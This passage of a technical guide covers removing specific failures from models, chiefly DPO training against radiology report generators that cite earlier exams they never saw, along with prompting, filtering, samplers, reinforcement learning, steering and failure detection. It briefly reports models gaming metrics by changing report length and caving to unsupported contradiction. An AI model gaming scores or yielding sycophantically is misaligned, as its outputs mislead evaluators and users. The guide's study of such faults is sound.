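Suppose training raises the log-probability of a rewritten line by 0.5 and lowers that of the original line by 3. Suppose it also lowers the log-probability of the unrelated lines by 1 in the rejected report but leaves it unchanged in the preferred one, which can happen because the lines before them differ. The gap between the two reports is then 3.5 + γ, which is 4.5 with the standard loss (γ = 1) and 3.5 with γ = 0. The extra 1 comes from making ordinary, correct sentences less likely, and setting γ = 0 stops the loss from rewarding this.

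Setting γ = 0 has a weakness when all the edits in a report are deletions. The preferred answer then has no relevant lines, so training can lower the loss only by making the deleted lines less probable, and the pair provides no signal about what to write instead.

The researchers trained each version for 12,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, about ten passes through the data, with β set to 0.1. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, ranked the checkpoints on a separate validation set by clinical accuracy and by references to earlier exams, and tested the one with the best average rank.

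### Results on 1,383 studies

The researchers scored each model's test-set reports against both the radiologists' original reports and versions that GPT-4 had edited. Reports from a model that has stopped citing earlier exams will match the originals less closely, even if the model reads the X-ray perfectly.

The table gives two measures of clinical accuracy. RadGraph-F1 measures how closely two reports agree on clinical findings and the relations between them, and higher is better. RadCliQ-v1 combines several measures to approximate a radiologist's judgement, and lower is better. In each accuracy column, the first number is the score against the original reports and the second is against the edited ones.

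| Model | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports affected | RadGraph-F1 | RadCliQ-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.201 / 0.192 | 1.391 / 1.378 |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.260 / 0.252 | 1.015 / 1.001 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.194 / 0.193 | 1.335 / 1.285 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.175 / 0.176 | 1.419 / 1.362 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.197 / 0.195 | 1.360 / 1.316 |

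The suppression rate, the percentage drop in lines citing an unseen exam, was 69% for γ = 1, 79% for γ = 0.5 and 71% for γ = 0. These drops are far too large to be chance. The share of affected reports fell much less, by 47%, 60% and 51%. An affected report had 2.6 such lines on average before training and 1.3 to 1.5 afterwards, so DPO was better at reducing repeated references than at producing reports with none. The share of affected reports is probably the more useful figure for a radiologist. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of reports were still affected, so someone would have to check them all.

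Clinical accuracy barely changed with γ at 1 or 0. The only significant change was an improvement in RadCliQ-v1 for γ = 1 when scored against the edited reports, and some of that may simply reflect the missing comparisons. With γ = 0.5, RadGraph-F1 fell significantly when scored against the original reports. BLEU, a measure of shared wording, fell for all three DPO models.

Surprisingly, the table shows that SFT improved clinical accuracy far more than any version of DPO, though it had almost no effect on the fault. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that reports that mention earlier exams describe harder cases, so training on them helps more. The starting model may also have needed more training of any kind. The obvious next experiment is to run DPO on the SFT model, but the paper doesn't report one.

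### The keyword detector

All these counts come from a keyword search. With advice from radiologists, Banerjee and colleagues listed 43 strings, including "unchanged", "compar", "again", "new" and "lower", and flagged every sentence that contained at least one.

Such a search will produce false positives. "Lower" matches "left lower lobe", which is part of the lung, and "change" matches "degenerative changes". *RA-RRG* (2025), which describes another report generator, makes a similar point about "increased interstitial marking", an abnormality that a single image can show.

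To check the search, a radiologist or radiology resident read each of 165 generated reports, one from each of the five models for each of 33 studies, without knowing which model wrote it. The search and the reader found the same number of references in 135 reports. The search found more in 22 of the other 30, and it averaged 0.76 references per report, compared with 0.63 for the readers.

The search is good enough to establish a large drop, but less useful for estimating how much of the fault remains. If some of the lines it flags are correct, its count will never reach zero, even for a perfect model. However, the readers' own counts gave lower suppression rates than the search did, at 46%, 69% and 60%. These figures are rough because they are based on 33 reports per model.

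### What 33 studies can settle

The readers also noted whether each report contained a major error, meaning a discrepancy with the original report that would probably affect the patient's care. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Reports citing an earlier exam | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11 of 33 (33%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| SFT | 15 of 33 (45%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
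| DPO, γ = 1 | 8 of 33 (24%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 6 of 33 (18%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 6 of 33 (18%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |

The rise from 64% to 85% is a difference of only seven reports, from 21 out of 33 to 28 out of 33. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 78% for the first rate and about 69% to 93% for the second. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of reports as independent, gives a p-value of 0.09. If the training had done no harm, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time.

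The sets aren't independent, because both models reported on the same 33 patients. A better test uses only the patients whose two verdicts differ. Its p-value is 0.016 if seven reports got worse and none got better, but 0.14 if twelve got worse and five got better. Both splits fit the published totals, and Banerjee and colleagues don't say how many reports changed in each direction.

The RadGraph-F1 drop on 1,383 studies is the better reason to think that training with γ = 0.5 did some harm, though γ itself may not be the cause. It would be odd for a halfway setting to do worse than both extremes, and each setting seems to have had only one training run. The rule for choosing a checkpoint could also have picked one that traded away more accuracy for suppression.

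The small sample also leaves it uncertain whether training increased major errors. The share of reports with major errors was 64% both before and after training with the standard loss, but the margin of error on that difference is about 23 points either way, again treating the two sets as independent. A team would need about 330 reports from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 64% to 74%. The starting model made major errors in nearly two-thirds of its reports, so it was far from ready for a clinic whether or not it cited missing exams.

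### Did SFT get a fair test?

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary, because SFT on the same edited reports had failed. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from those reports, and the keyword search still flagged 23,169 lines in the 19,806 preferred reports, or 1.17 per report. GPT-4 had labelled 10,583 of these lines "none" and left them alone, and had rewritten the other 12,586 without removing every reference.

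The SFT model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, close to the 1.17 in the reports it was trained on. The similar rates are some evidence that it learned to imitate those reports, but they don't prove it, because models don't always reproduce the rate in their data. For instance, the radiologists' original test reports contain 3.4 flagged lines each, and the starting model wrote only 1.34.

A fairer comparison would use only edited reports that the search doesn't flag, both as SFT examples and as the preferred responses in the DPO pairs. This would take little work, since the filter is a keyword search. The existing experiment shows that DPO can work with badly cleaned data on which SFT fails, but it leaves open whether SFT would also fail with good data.

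### How DPO can do better than its own examples

The DPO models wrote between 0.28 and 0.42 flagged lines per report, far fewer than the 1.17 in the reports they were taught to prefer. This can happen because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair rather than by imitating the preferred one.

Suppose 100 reports each contain one sentence about the heart, and all 100 sentences cite an earlier exam. An editor fixes 60 and misses 40. A model trained on the edited reports with SFT fits them best by giving the citing version a probability of 0.40, because 40 of the 100 sentences still do.

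For DPO, the same reports form 100 pairs. In the 40 that the editor missed, the two answers are identical, so the gap between them is always zero and the pairs have no effect on training. In the other 60, the clean version is preferred, so each pair lowers the probability of the citing version relative to the clean one. If the starting model gave the two versions equal probability, and training shifts the log odds by 2 toward the clean version, the citing version's probability drops to 0.12. With β at 0.1, each of the 60 pairs would still have a weight of 0.45, close to the initial 0.5, so the probability would keep falling.

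The loss has no target citation rate of 40%. Given these pairs, less citing always lowers the loss, and only the shrinking weights and the end of training stop the rate from falling further.

This works only if the references the editor missed resemble those it removed. GPT-4 rewrote one line comparing an opacity with a "prior chest radiograph" as "Findings show increased opacity", followed by its location. The word "increased" still implies an earlier exam, and DPO makes it more likely because it is in the preferred answer. If GPT-4 often missed this wording, the references that survived training should be concentrated in it. Banerjee and colleagues could have checked this by counting each of the 43 strings separately, but they report only totals.

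### Cleaning the training reports

Two years earlier, Ramesh and colleagues had tried to fix the problem by removing references to earlier exams from the training data. Having GPT-3 rewrite every sentence in MIMIC-CXR would have cost an estimated $92,000, or $16,560 with a filter to pick out the sentences that needed it. Instead, they used 103 hand-edited reports to train and test a small language model that marks each word to keep or remove. The model cut keyword hits across the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074, a drop of 68%. Because it could only delete words, it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

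They then retrained a system that builds its reports by picking existing reports or sentences to match the image. Its best score for similarity to the reference reports rose only from 0.2292 to 0.2351. A radiologist and two medical students had removed mentions of earlier exams from the test set's reference reports, so the gain may partly reflect a match in style. The published counts of such mentions cover the training reports, not the retrained system's output, which makes it hard to compare the method with DPO.

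*RA-RRG* offers better evidence that clean data can be enough. It trained a model on key phrases stripped of comparisons, and the word "prior" appeared in only 0.98% of the model's reports, compared with 7.7% and 24.3% for two systems trained on sentences that kept the comparisons. The three systems differ in other ways too, but a rate this low without preference pairs is evidence against DPO being necessary.

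Li and colleagues object that cleaning is expensive, has to be repeated for every new model, and leaves a model unable to describe real changes when an earlier exam is available. The last objection also applies to DPO. In all 19,806 pairs, the preferred report is the one with fewer comparisons, and the model had no access to the earlier exam. The pairs therefore don't teach a model to start making comparisons if a hospital later supplies an earlier exam.

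Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. They record how the model's internal activations differ between paired reports with and without references to earlier exams, and use the differences to extract a direction that represents such references. They then shift the activations away from that direction as the model generates a report. The method can be switched off whenever an earlier exam is available. On MIMIC-CXR, it lowered a classifier's average estimated probability that a report mentions the past from 0.237 to 0.189, a drop of about a fifth, and improved accuracy on standard findings. It worked less well on LLaVA-Med, which feeds image features into a language model much as Banerjee and colleagues' system does.

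### Supplying the earlier exam

Another remedy is to give the model the earlier exams that its reports cite. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. One learned from single images. The other also received additional views, the reason for the exam, technical details and up to two earlier studies, when available.

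They tested both versions without any of this context and searched the output for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison. In the findings section, the share of reports with a match fell from 22.9% for the first version to 10.7% for the second, a relative reduction of 53%. In the impression, the short summary at the end, it fell from 43.8% to 25.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. The second version was never trained on rejected answers or edited reports.

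The likely reason is that many training examples now included the earlier exam, so the model could learn when a word like "unchanged" belongs. Without the earlier exam, it could only learn that radiologists often write the word. Kang and colleagues also worded the prompt differently for patients with and without earlier studies, which clearly signaled to the model whether there was anything to compare. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which includes the earlier image and findings only when they exist.

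For a hospital with an accessible archive, this looks like the better first step because it gives the radiologist a real comparison as well as removing a false one. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a model given the context in both training and use also reported findings more accurately. But a quarter of the impressions still contained a comparison when there was nothing to compare, and some patients have no earlier exam. The experiment also didn't measure how often the model described a change wrongly when it did have the earlier images. Preference pairs could address the remaining errors, provided some of them reward correct comparisons.

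### Preference training in radiology since 2024

Most later work has used preference pairs to make reports more accurate in general. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) uses the radiologist's report as the preferred answer and a randomly chosen report on another patient as the rejected one. These pairs need no extra annotation, and training on them improved the main accuracy score of all three types of model tested on MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist who compared 100 pairs of reports preferred the DPO model's version in 33 cases and the original model's in 7, with the rest tied. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, though it reflects only one person's judgement. On a dataset from Indiana with a different reporting style, three of five model versions got slightly worse.

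Random pairs shouldn't reduce references to missing exams much, since the preferred and rejected reports contain them equally often. In one of the published examples, the reference to a previous X-ray disappears after training. But the new report describes a large fluid collection on the right side of the chest, and then a "small to moderate" one on the same side.

Other researchers choose the rejected answers more carefully. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RRG-DPO*, retrieve them from the training reports and add a loss term that protects sentences on which the two reports don't conflict. *CheXPO* (2025) focuses on questions that are hard for the model. Using pairs drawn from only 5% of its SFT examples, it improved performance on chest X-ray questions by a relative 8.9%. *CheXalign* (2024) uses automatic scores to pick the better of two reports. It found that a model can raise such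 scores merely by changing the length of its reports, so it introduced a score that corrects for length.

Two papers from 2026 criticise the preference pairs themselves. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* argues that two radiology reports differ so much in irrelevant wording that plain DPO misses the clinical differences. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* notes that radiologists often leave visible findings out of their reports, so a rejected answer may correctly mention a finding that the preferred answer omits.

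Editing a single report avoids much of both problems, because the two versions share the radiologist's style and anything the radiologist left out is missing from both. However, where GPT-4 deleted lines, the preferred report can have less content than the rejected one.

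## Deciding whether to train the failure out

Preference training requires preference pairs, a training run and a round of tests afterwards. Other remedies require less, and a few can be used on a model the team can't train, so it makes sense to rule out these remedies first. The choice depends mostly on how much access the team has to the model and whether a program can recognise the failure.

### Telling the model not to

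A team can put an instruction in the prompt, such as "Do not compare this image with an earlier exam unless the input includes one." This works through any interface and adds a few tokens to each request. If the instruction does harm, the team can remove it in a minute.

Few researchers have measured how well this works on one named fault. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested a form of sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. After the model answered a question from a set of clues, someone asserted the opposite without evidence, and the model kept its answer only 16% of the time. Instructing it to resist pressure and to trust other sources in proportion to their stated reliability raised this to 23%. Failures therefore fell from 84% to 77%, a suppression rate of 8%. Preference training instead raised the share of answers kept to about 74%, a suppression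 rate of 69%.

A current frontier model would probably follow the instruction better. But many domain-specific models are about this small, and a model that saw only one prompt format in its domain training may barely respond to a new instruction. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) warns that telling a model which words to avoid may make it use them more, which researchers call the Pink Elephant problem.

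Adding an instruction to the prompt is still the first thing to try. The team needs a test set whichever remedy it chooses, and it can run the new prompt on that set the same day.

### Filtering and rewriting the output

A filter runs the detector on each finished answer. When it flags one, the system can delete the offending sentence, generate another answer, or have a second model rewrite the text. None of this requires access to the model's weights.

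Regenerating answers that show the failure takes little extra compute when the failure is rare. If a share q of answers show the failure and attempts are independent, the model has to write 1/(1 − q) answers on average to get a clean one. At a failure rate of 2%, that is 1.02 answers. Banerjee and colleagues' starting model had a failure rate of 51.6%, so it would need 2.07 answers on average, and 3.7% of cases would still have no clean report after five attempts. The attempts aren't really independent, though. If the model makes a false comparison for an X-ray once, it will probably do so again for the same X-ray, so the true average is higher.

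GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references when it rewrote the radiology reports. A newer model would probably miss fewer, but an editor that works from the text alone can't supply a finding that only the image shows, so it would still have to delete some lines.

A filter also applies every detector mistake to live answers. A keyword filter, for example, would delete some correct findings along with the false comparisons. When the detector is used to build training data instead, people can find and fix its mistakes before they reach a patient's report.

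### Blocking words as the model writes

Constrained decoding changes which tokens the model can pick. Its simplest form is token banning, which sets a token's score so low that the model never picks it. But the first token of an unwanted word often begins many acceptable words too. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

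Researchers tested token banning on Gemma-3-12B as it wrote fiction, banning clichés that language models use far more often than people do. Banning 8,000 of these patterns made the text repetitive and incoherent, and GPT-5's quality score for it fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Their alternative, the Antislop sampler, waits until a whole banned pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again from there. The new probability is

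$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Before it picks the replacement, the sampler discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading token's, so that it doesn't pick something absurd.

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, the fraction is 0.1, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, which is below the 0.1 fraction, so the sampler discards it and writes "Tapestry". If the two probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.3, the ban would have cut "Tapestry" to 0.006 and the sampler would have picked "Mural".

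At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and writing quality rose slightly. At s = 0.4, it removed about 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary writing but still allowed a phrase when it was requested in the prompt. The sampler can also ban sentence structures. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a ban on the "not X, but Y" family of constructions eliminated them.

These results are excellent for clichés, where the wording itself is the fault, but they carry over less well to false statements. A full-strength ban on "lower" would prevent a report generator from naming the lower lobes of the lungs. A weaker ban allows a word when the model gives it a high probability, but the model may give a false "unchanged" as high a probability as a correct "lower". Blocking the word may not block the claim, either. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models replaced banned words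 with spelling variants and related forms, and a report generator that can't write "unchanged" could write "no new opacity" instead.

The sampler needs an interface that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step and can continue a half-written answer. A team that runs its own model has such an interface, but a customer of a commercial chat service may not.

### When a slower sampler costs more than training

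Going back and resampling slows generation. The sampler generated 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000. The same work therefore takes 3.2 times as many GPU-hours with the shorter list and 25 times as many with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Lists that long are unusual, and their faster implementation checks for banned patterns only after generating each chunk of text, so it discards more text than it needs to.

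Training costs a lot once but adds almost nothing to each answer. Let T be the cost of training in GPU-hours, H the GPU-hours that the model would use to serve its answers without the sampler, and m the multiple by which the sampler raises them. The two remedies cost the same when

$$H = \frac{T}{m - 1}$$

An example job in AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, gives a rough upper figure for T. The job uses four machines with eight H100 GPUs each and runs for at most 18,000 seconds (five hours), or 160 GPU-hours. The table also gives the break-even with 2,000 GPU-hours added for building pairs and testing the result. This assumes $8,000 of labour and a price of $4 per GPU-hour. The times in brackets are for one GPU that is always busy.

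| Throughput lost | Serving cost | Break-even, training run alone | Break-even, with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 1.05 times | 3,040 GPU-hours (4 months) | 41,040 GPU-hours (4.7 years) |
| 69% | 3.2 times | 72 GPU-hours (3 days) | 970 GPU-hours (40 days) |
| 96% | 25 times | 6.7 GPU-hours (7 hours) | 90 GPU-hours (4 days) |

With thousands of banned patterns, training almost immediately saves more compute than it uses, but the list for a single fault might have only 40 entries. Banerjee and colleagues' starting model wrote 1.34 flagged lines per report, so the sampler would go back once or twice per report and discard a few tokens each time. If this slows generation by roughly 5%, which is a guess, the sampler could use less compute than training for as long as the hospital uses the model.

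The calculation also assumes that the GPU is already fully used. A GPU that is busy for 10% of the day would be busy for 32% if the compute rose 3.2-fold, so the hospital would pay nothing extra, though its radiologists would wait a little longer. If the compute rose 25-fold, the hospital would need two and a half GPUs.

The sampler can also supply training data, since it records an unwanted token and some acceptable replacements each time it backtracks. Training Gemma-3-12B on these records with DPO removed 80% to 82% of the banned patterns but lowered its writing quality by 5 to 13 points. A loss that Paech and colleagues designed for single tokens removed 83% to 92% and left quality roughly unchanged.

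### Training on clean answers or on pairs

SFT on clean answers requires being able to train the model, but it doesn't require rejected answers, and a team may already have suitable examples. It can be enough when the examples are free of the fault. It failed on the radiology reports, but those still contained many of the references the training was meant to remove.

Yang and Yeung ran a comparison without that flaw. In their main test, the source that contradicts the model comes with a stated accuracy, and the model should switch its answer only if that accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the source is right 75% of the time, a model that is 70% confident should switch, but one that is 80% confident should not. A formula gives the correct decision in every case, so none of the example answers is wrong.

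Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right decision 64% of the time. Stating the rule in an instruction raised this to 72%, but putting worked examples in the prompt lowered it to 46%. SFT on the correct answers lowered it to 50%, and the model's decisions then hardly depended on the stated reliability. DPO on pairs with those same answers as the preferred responses reached 85%, and IPO, another preference loss, reached 86%.

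This is good evidence that rejected answers can matter even when the preferred ones are flawless. The comparison doesn't fully separate imitation from contrast, because the DPO loss included an extra term that raises the probability of the preferred answers, as SFT does. Yang and Yeung also kept the other training settings fixed, and settings that suit DPO may not suit SFT. The gap may arise because the two possible answers to a question share most of their tokens. Much of the SFT training signal comes from those shared tokens, while in DPO many of their contributions cancel out.

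In Yang and Yeung's other experiment, training on preference pairs destroyed some of the model's ability to tell a reliable source from a worthless one. The pairs taught the model to resist bare contradiction and accept reasoned corrections, but their labels didn't depend on how reliable the source was. Before training, the model accepted the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the worthless one 52% of the time. Yang and Yeung then trained it with different weights on accepting corrections. At the lowest weight, it never accepted the reliable source and rejected the worthless one 85% of the time. At the highest, it accepted the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the worthless one.

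A report generator could learn to leave out correct comparisons if every pair prefers the report with fewer comparisons, as in Banerjee and colleagues' data. Preference training suits a team that can supply both a preferred and a rejected version of an answer and, where the same words are sometimes right, can include cases where they are right as well as cases where they are wrong.

### Penalising the failure with reinforcement learning

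In reinforcement learning, the team writes a program that scores the model's own answers, so it doesn't have to write correct answers itself. The program gives a low score or none to an answer with the target failure.

*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent model that transcribes documents. Such models sometimes get stuck repeating the same fragment. During reinforcement learning, an answer scores zero if it exceeds its task's length limit or ends with a short run of tokens repeated more than a set number of times. Otherwise, the score for a transcription depends on how closely its text, tables and charts match a reference.

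The accuracy score matters as much as the repetition penalty. A model could avoid repetition by stopping after one line, but the missing text would lower its accuracy score. Preference pairs lack this safeguard unless someone designs them to include it. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's current outputs, which suits a fault like looping, where an early mistake leads to the next one. It is hard to tell how much a penalty achieves by itself when it is combined with other rewards.

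The drawback is the compute required. The model has to generate many answers during training, and most of them are no help in correcting a rare fault. Methods of this kind compare several answers to the same prompt. If 1% of answers loop and the model writes 16 per prompt, only 15% of the prompts produce even one looping answer. For the rest, every answer gets the same penalty, so the model doesn't learn to avoid looping. Using prompts that are known to cause the fault helps.

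The scoring rule also needs care, because training will push the model towards any faults the rule misses. A rule that checks for repetition only at the end of an answer would miss a loop followed by one ordinary sentence. Reinforcement learning makes most sense when a program can reliably recognise the fault, good answers are hard to write in advance, and the team already has the equipment.

### Editing activations or weights

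Activation steering, which Li, Liu and colleagues used on radiology reports, shifts the numbers that pass between the model's layers away from a direction v that represents the fault. The system replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. This adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but it requires the weights and control over the software that runs them.

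The radiology version reduced references to the past only modestly. More generally, Yang and Yeung point out that steering applies the same strength everywhere, so it can't adjust to whether the behaviour is right in a particular case. This limit matters less if the surrounding software can detect when the behaviour is right and switch the steering off.

Weight subtraction changes the model permanently. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour, takes the difference between the copy's weights before and after fine-tuning, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the weights of the model in use. For a report generator, the team would train the copy to cite missing exams as often as possible.

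Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tried this on a model that controls a simulated robot arm and had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. They removed one skill at a time and tested all ten after each edit. Once the copies existed, an edit took less than a second. For five skills, the edit cut the target's success rate to 15% or less, while the other skills kept more than half of theirs on average. Three skills resisted the standard edit. For the last two, the edit disabled all ten skills.

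They then adjusted the strength of the five successful edits and tested them from new starting positions. Each removed skill failed on all 20 attempts. But the remaining skills kept an average of 52% of their earlier success, ranging from 78% after the best edit to 4% after the worst, and four of the five edits reduced at least one other skill to zero. Removing two skills together left the rest at 10%, and removing three or more left the robot unable to do anything.

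Robot control may be an especially hard case, since one bad movement can ruin a whole attempt, and the edit might do less harm to a language model. Still, a team that has built a faulty copy of its model has already collected faulty answers and paid for a training run, so it might as well pair those answers with corrected ones and use DPO.

### Hosted services that offer preference training

A team without its own GPUs can rent the training, provided that the model it uses belongs to a service that allows this.

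AWS offers DPO for three of Amazon's models, Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Lite and Pro accept images as well as text, so they could in principle be trained on X-rays or scanned pages. AWS recommends at least 1,000 pairs.

Google offers preference tuning for some Gemini models. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* trains Gemini 3.5 Flash. That guide suggests 100 to 500 examples. Support for the newest models may lag. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for Gemini 3.8 Flash without mentioning preference tuning. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* limits the method to text and strongly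 recommends SFT on the preferred answers first. Google bills for the prompt twice in each pair, which makes long prompts expensive.

Microsoft has offered DPO through its Foundry service. It announced DPO for the GPT-4.1 family in *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) and published a guide in February 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). These models are ageing, so a team should check their retirement dates before starting.

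OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a poor choice for new projects. According to its *Deprecations* page, since 2 July 2026 OpenAI has refused training jobs even from existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, including all fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027.

Together AI also hosts DPO, and is unusual in recommending it for reducing a specific failure. In its guide, the company advises customers to pair an answer that shows the failure with one that shows the behaviour they want, and to run SFT first if the task is far from the model's original training data.

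A hosted service may retire the base model, and the fix would be lost with it. For a fault that would be dangerous if it came back, keeping a copy of the weights is worth some extra expense.

### Choosing a remedy

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of how much access they need, from least to most. A team can combine them, for example by keeping a filter after training to catch the remaining failures.

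| Remedy | What the team needs | Main cost | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Any interface | A few tokens per request | A test on ordinary inputs shows that it works well enough |
| Filter that asks again | Any interface and an automatic detector | 1/(1 − q) answers per request, or more | The failure is rare and the detector seldom flags good answers |
| Filter that deletes or rewrites | Any interface and an automatic detector | Often a second model call | The answer loses nothing without the faulty part, or the text alone is enough to correct it |
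| Antislop sampler | Token probabilities | Up to 25 times the serving cost with very long lists, probably little with short ones | Particular words or sentence shapes are the fault |
| SFT | Training access and clean answers | One training run | The examples are truly clean, and a trial shows that imitation is enough |
| Preference training | Training access, with a faulty and a clean version of each answer | Building the pairs, then one or more training runs | The failure is common, cheaper remedies leave too much of it, and the pairs cover cases where the same words are right |
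| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Training access, a reliable scoring program and a score for the rest of the job | Many sampled answers during training | A program can recognise the failure, but good answers are hard to write in advance |
| Activation steering | Weights and the software that runs them | Finding the direction and the right strength | A partial reduction is enough, or the system must switch the remedy on and off |
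| Weight subtraction | Weights and a copy trained to show the fault | One training run and a test of every other ability | Rarely, because of the damage to other abilities |

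## Defining the failure and counting it

Operators usually report a fault as a complaint, such as "it goes haywire on tables", which is too vague to measure. To count the failure, a team first has to define which answers are faulty and find a detector that can apply the definition to thousands of answers. A small test can still miss a rare failure by chance and make it seem to be gone.

### From a complaint to a written definition

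Looping in document-transcription models is easy to recognise but hard to define. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In one, the model starts a table of antibiotic results correctly and then fills it with alternating 2s and 1s. In another, it writes "São Paulo, 74 (217) - 229" over and over.

"Repetitive output" is too vague a name for this fault, because documents also contain repetition. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, defines a loop for reasoning models as a section that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. That definition may work for reasoning in prose, but a correct transcription of a contents page with a row of 80 dots would seem to count as a loop.

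The definition therefore needs boundary cases, which are borderline examples, each labeled as a failure or not. For transcription, they might look like this.

| Output | Target failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one line of a table until it reaches the token limit | Yes | The page contains the line once |
| Contains forty identical cells | No, if the page does too | The transcription is correct |
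| Stops at the limit on a very dense page, without repeating | No | The limit is too low |
| Copies the page header into the main text | No | This is a separate fault with its own remedy |
| Repeats a phrase thirty times, then finishes the page | The team must decide | The text is wrong, but the model recovers |

How a detector counts the last case can reverse a result. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. On one prompt, tight loops in a 26-billion-parameter model rose from 2 of 8 runs to 7 of 8, yet many more runs ended naturally. The penalty would look harmful if the detector checked only for repetition, but could look helpful if it also required the output to hit the token limit.

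An easy way to find boundary cases is to have two experts separately label the same hundred answers. Where they disagree, the definition probably needs another line.

### Choosing a detector

| Detector | Suits | Typical mistakes | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Faults with predictable wording | Flags correct uses of a word, misses paraphrases | Almost nothing |
| Programmatic check | Faults of form, such as looping or broken JSON | Misses cases just outside its thresholds | Almost nothing |
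| Model judge | Faults of meaning | Errors that vary with the subject and the answer's style | One model call |
| Human reader | Anything that experts agree on | Lapses of attention, differences between readers | Minutes |

The radiology keyword search shows that a word list is appealing but produces false alarms. Looping is better suited to a programmatic check because a program can find repeated text without understanding it. Detecting a false statement about an image usually requires a judge or a reader who can see the image.

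LLM judges vary a lot in accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in which their accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. Detectors also work well together, since a program can pick out suspicious answers from a large set and people can then read only those.

### Checking the detector against expert readers

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and the team should measure them separately. Its sensitivity s is the share of faulty answers that it flags, so its miss rate is 1 − s. Its specificity c is the share of clean answers that it passes, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − c. If the true failure rate is θ, the detector will on average report

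$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are faulty, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty answers and 198 clean ones, so the measured failure rate is 2.9%. Training then removes 90% of the failures. The detector now flags 9 faulty answers and 200 clean ones, so the measured rate falls only to 2.1%, which gives a suppression rate of 27% instead of the true 90%.

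Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from epidemiology, which solves the same equation for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

They estimate s and c from answers that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. In one of their examples, with a measured rate of 30%, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. An interval that wide is no help when the failure rate is 1%. In the example above, taking the specificity to be 97.5% when it is 98% would change the corrected rate from 1% to 0.4%.

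For a rare failure, it is simpler for people to read everything the detector flags. Reading the 288 flagged answers would remove all 198 false alarms. The 10 missed failures are harder to find because they are spread among 9,712 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none of them. A better way to measure sensitivity is to collect a hundred known failures, from user complaints or difficult inputs, and count how many the detector catches. This will probably overestimate sensitivity, since people notice blatant failures first.

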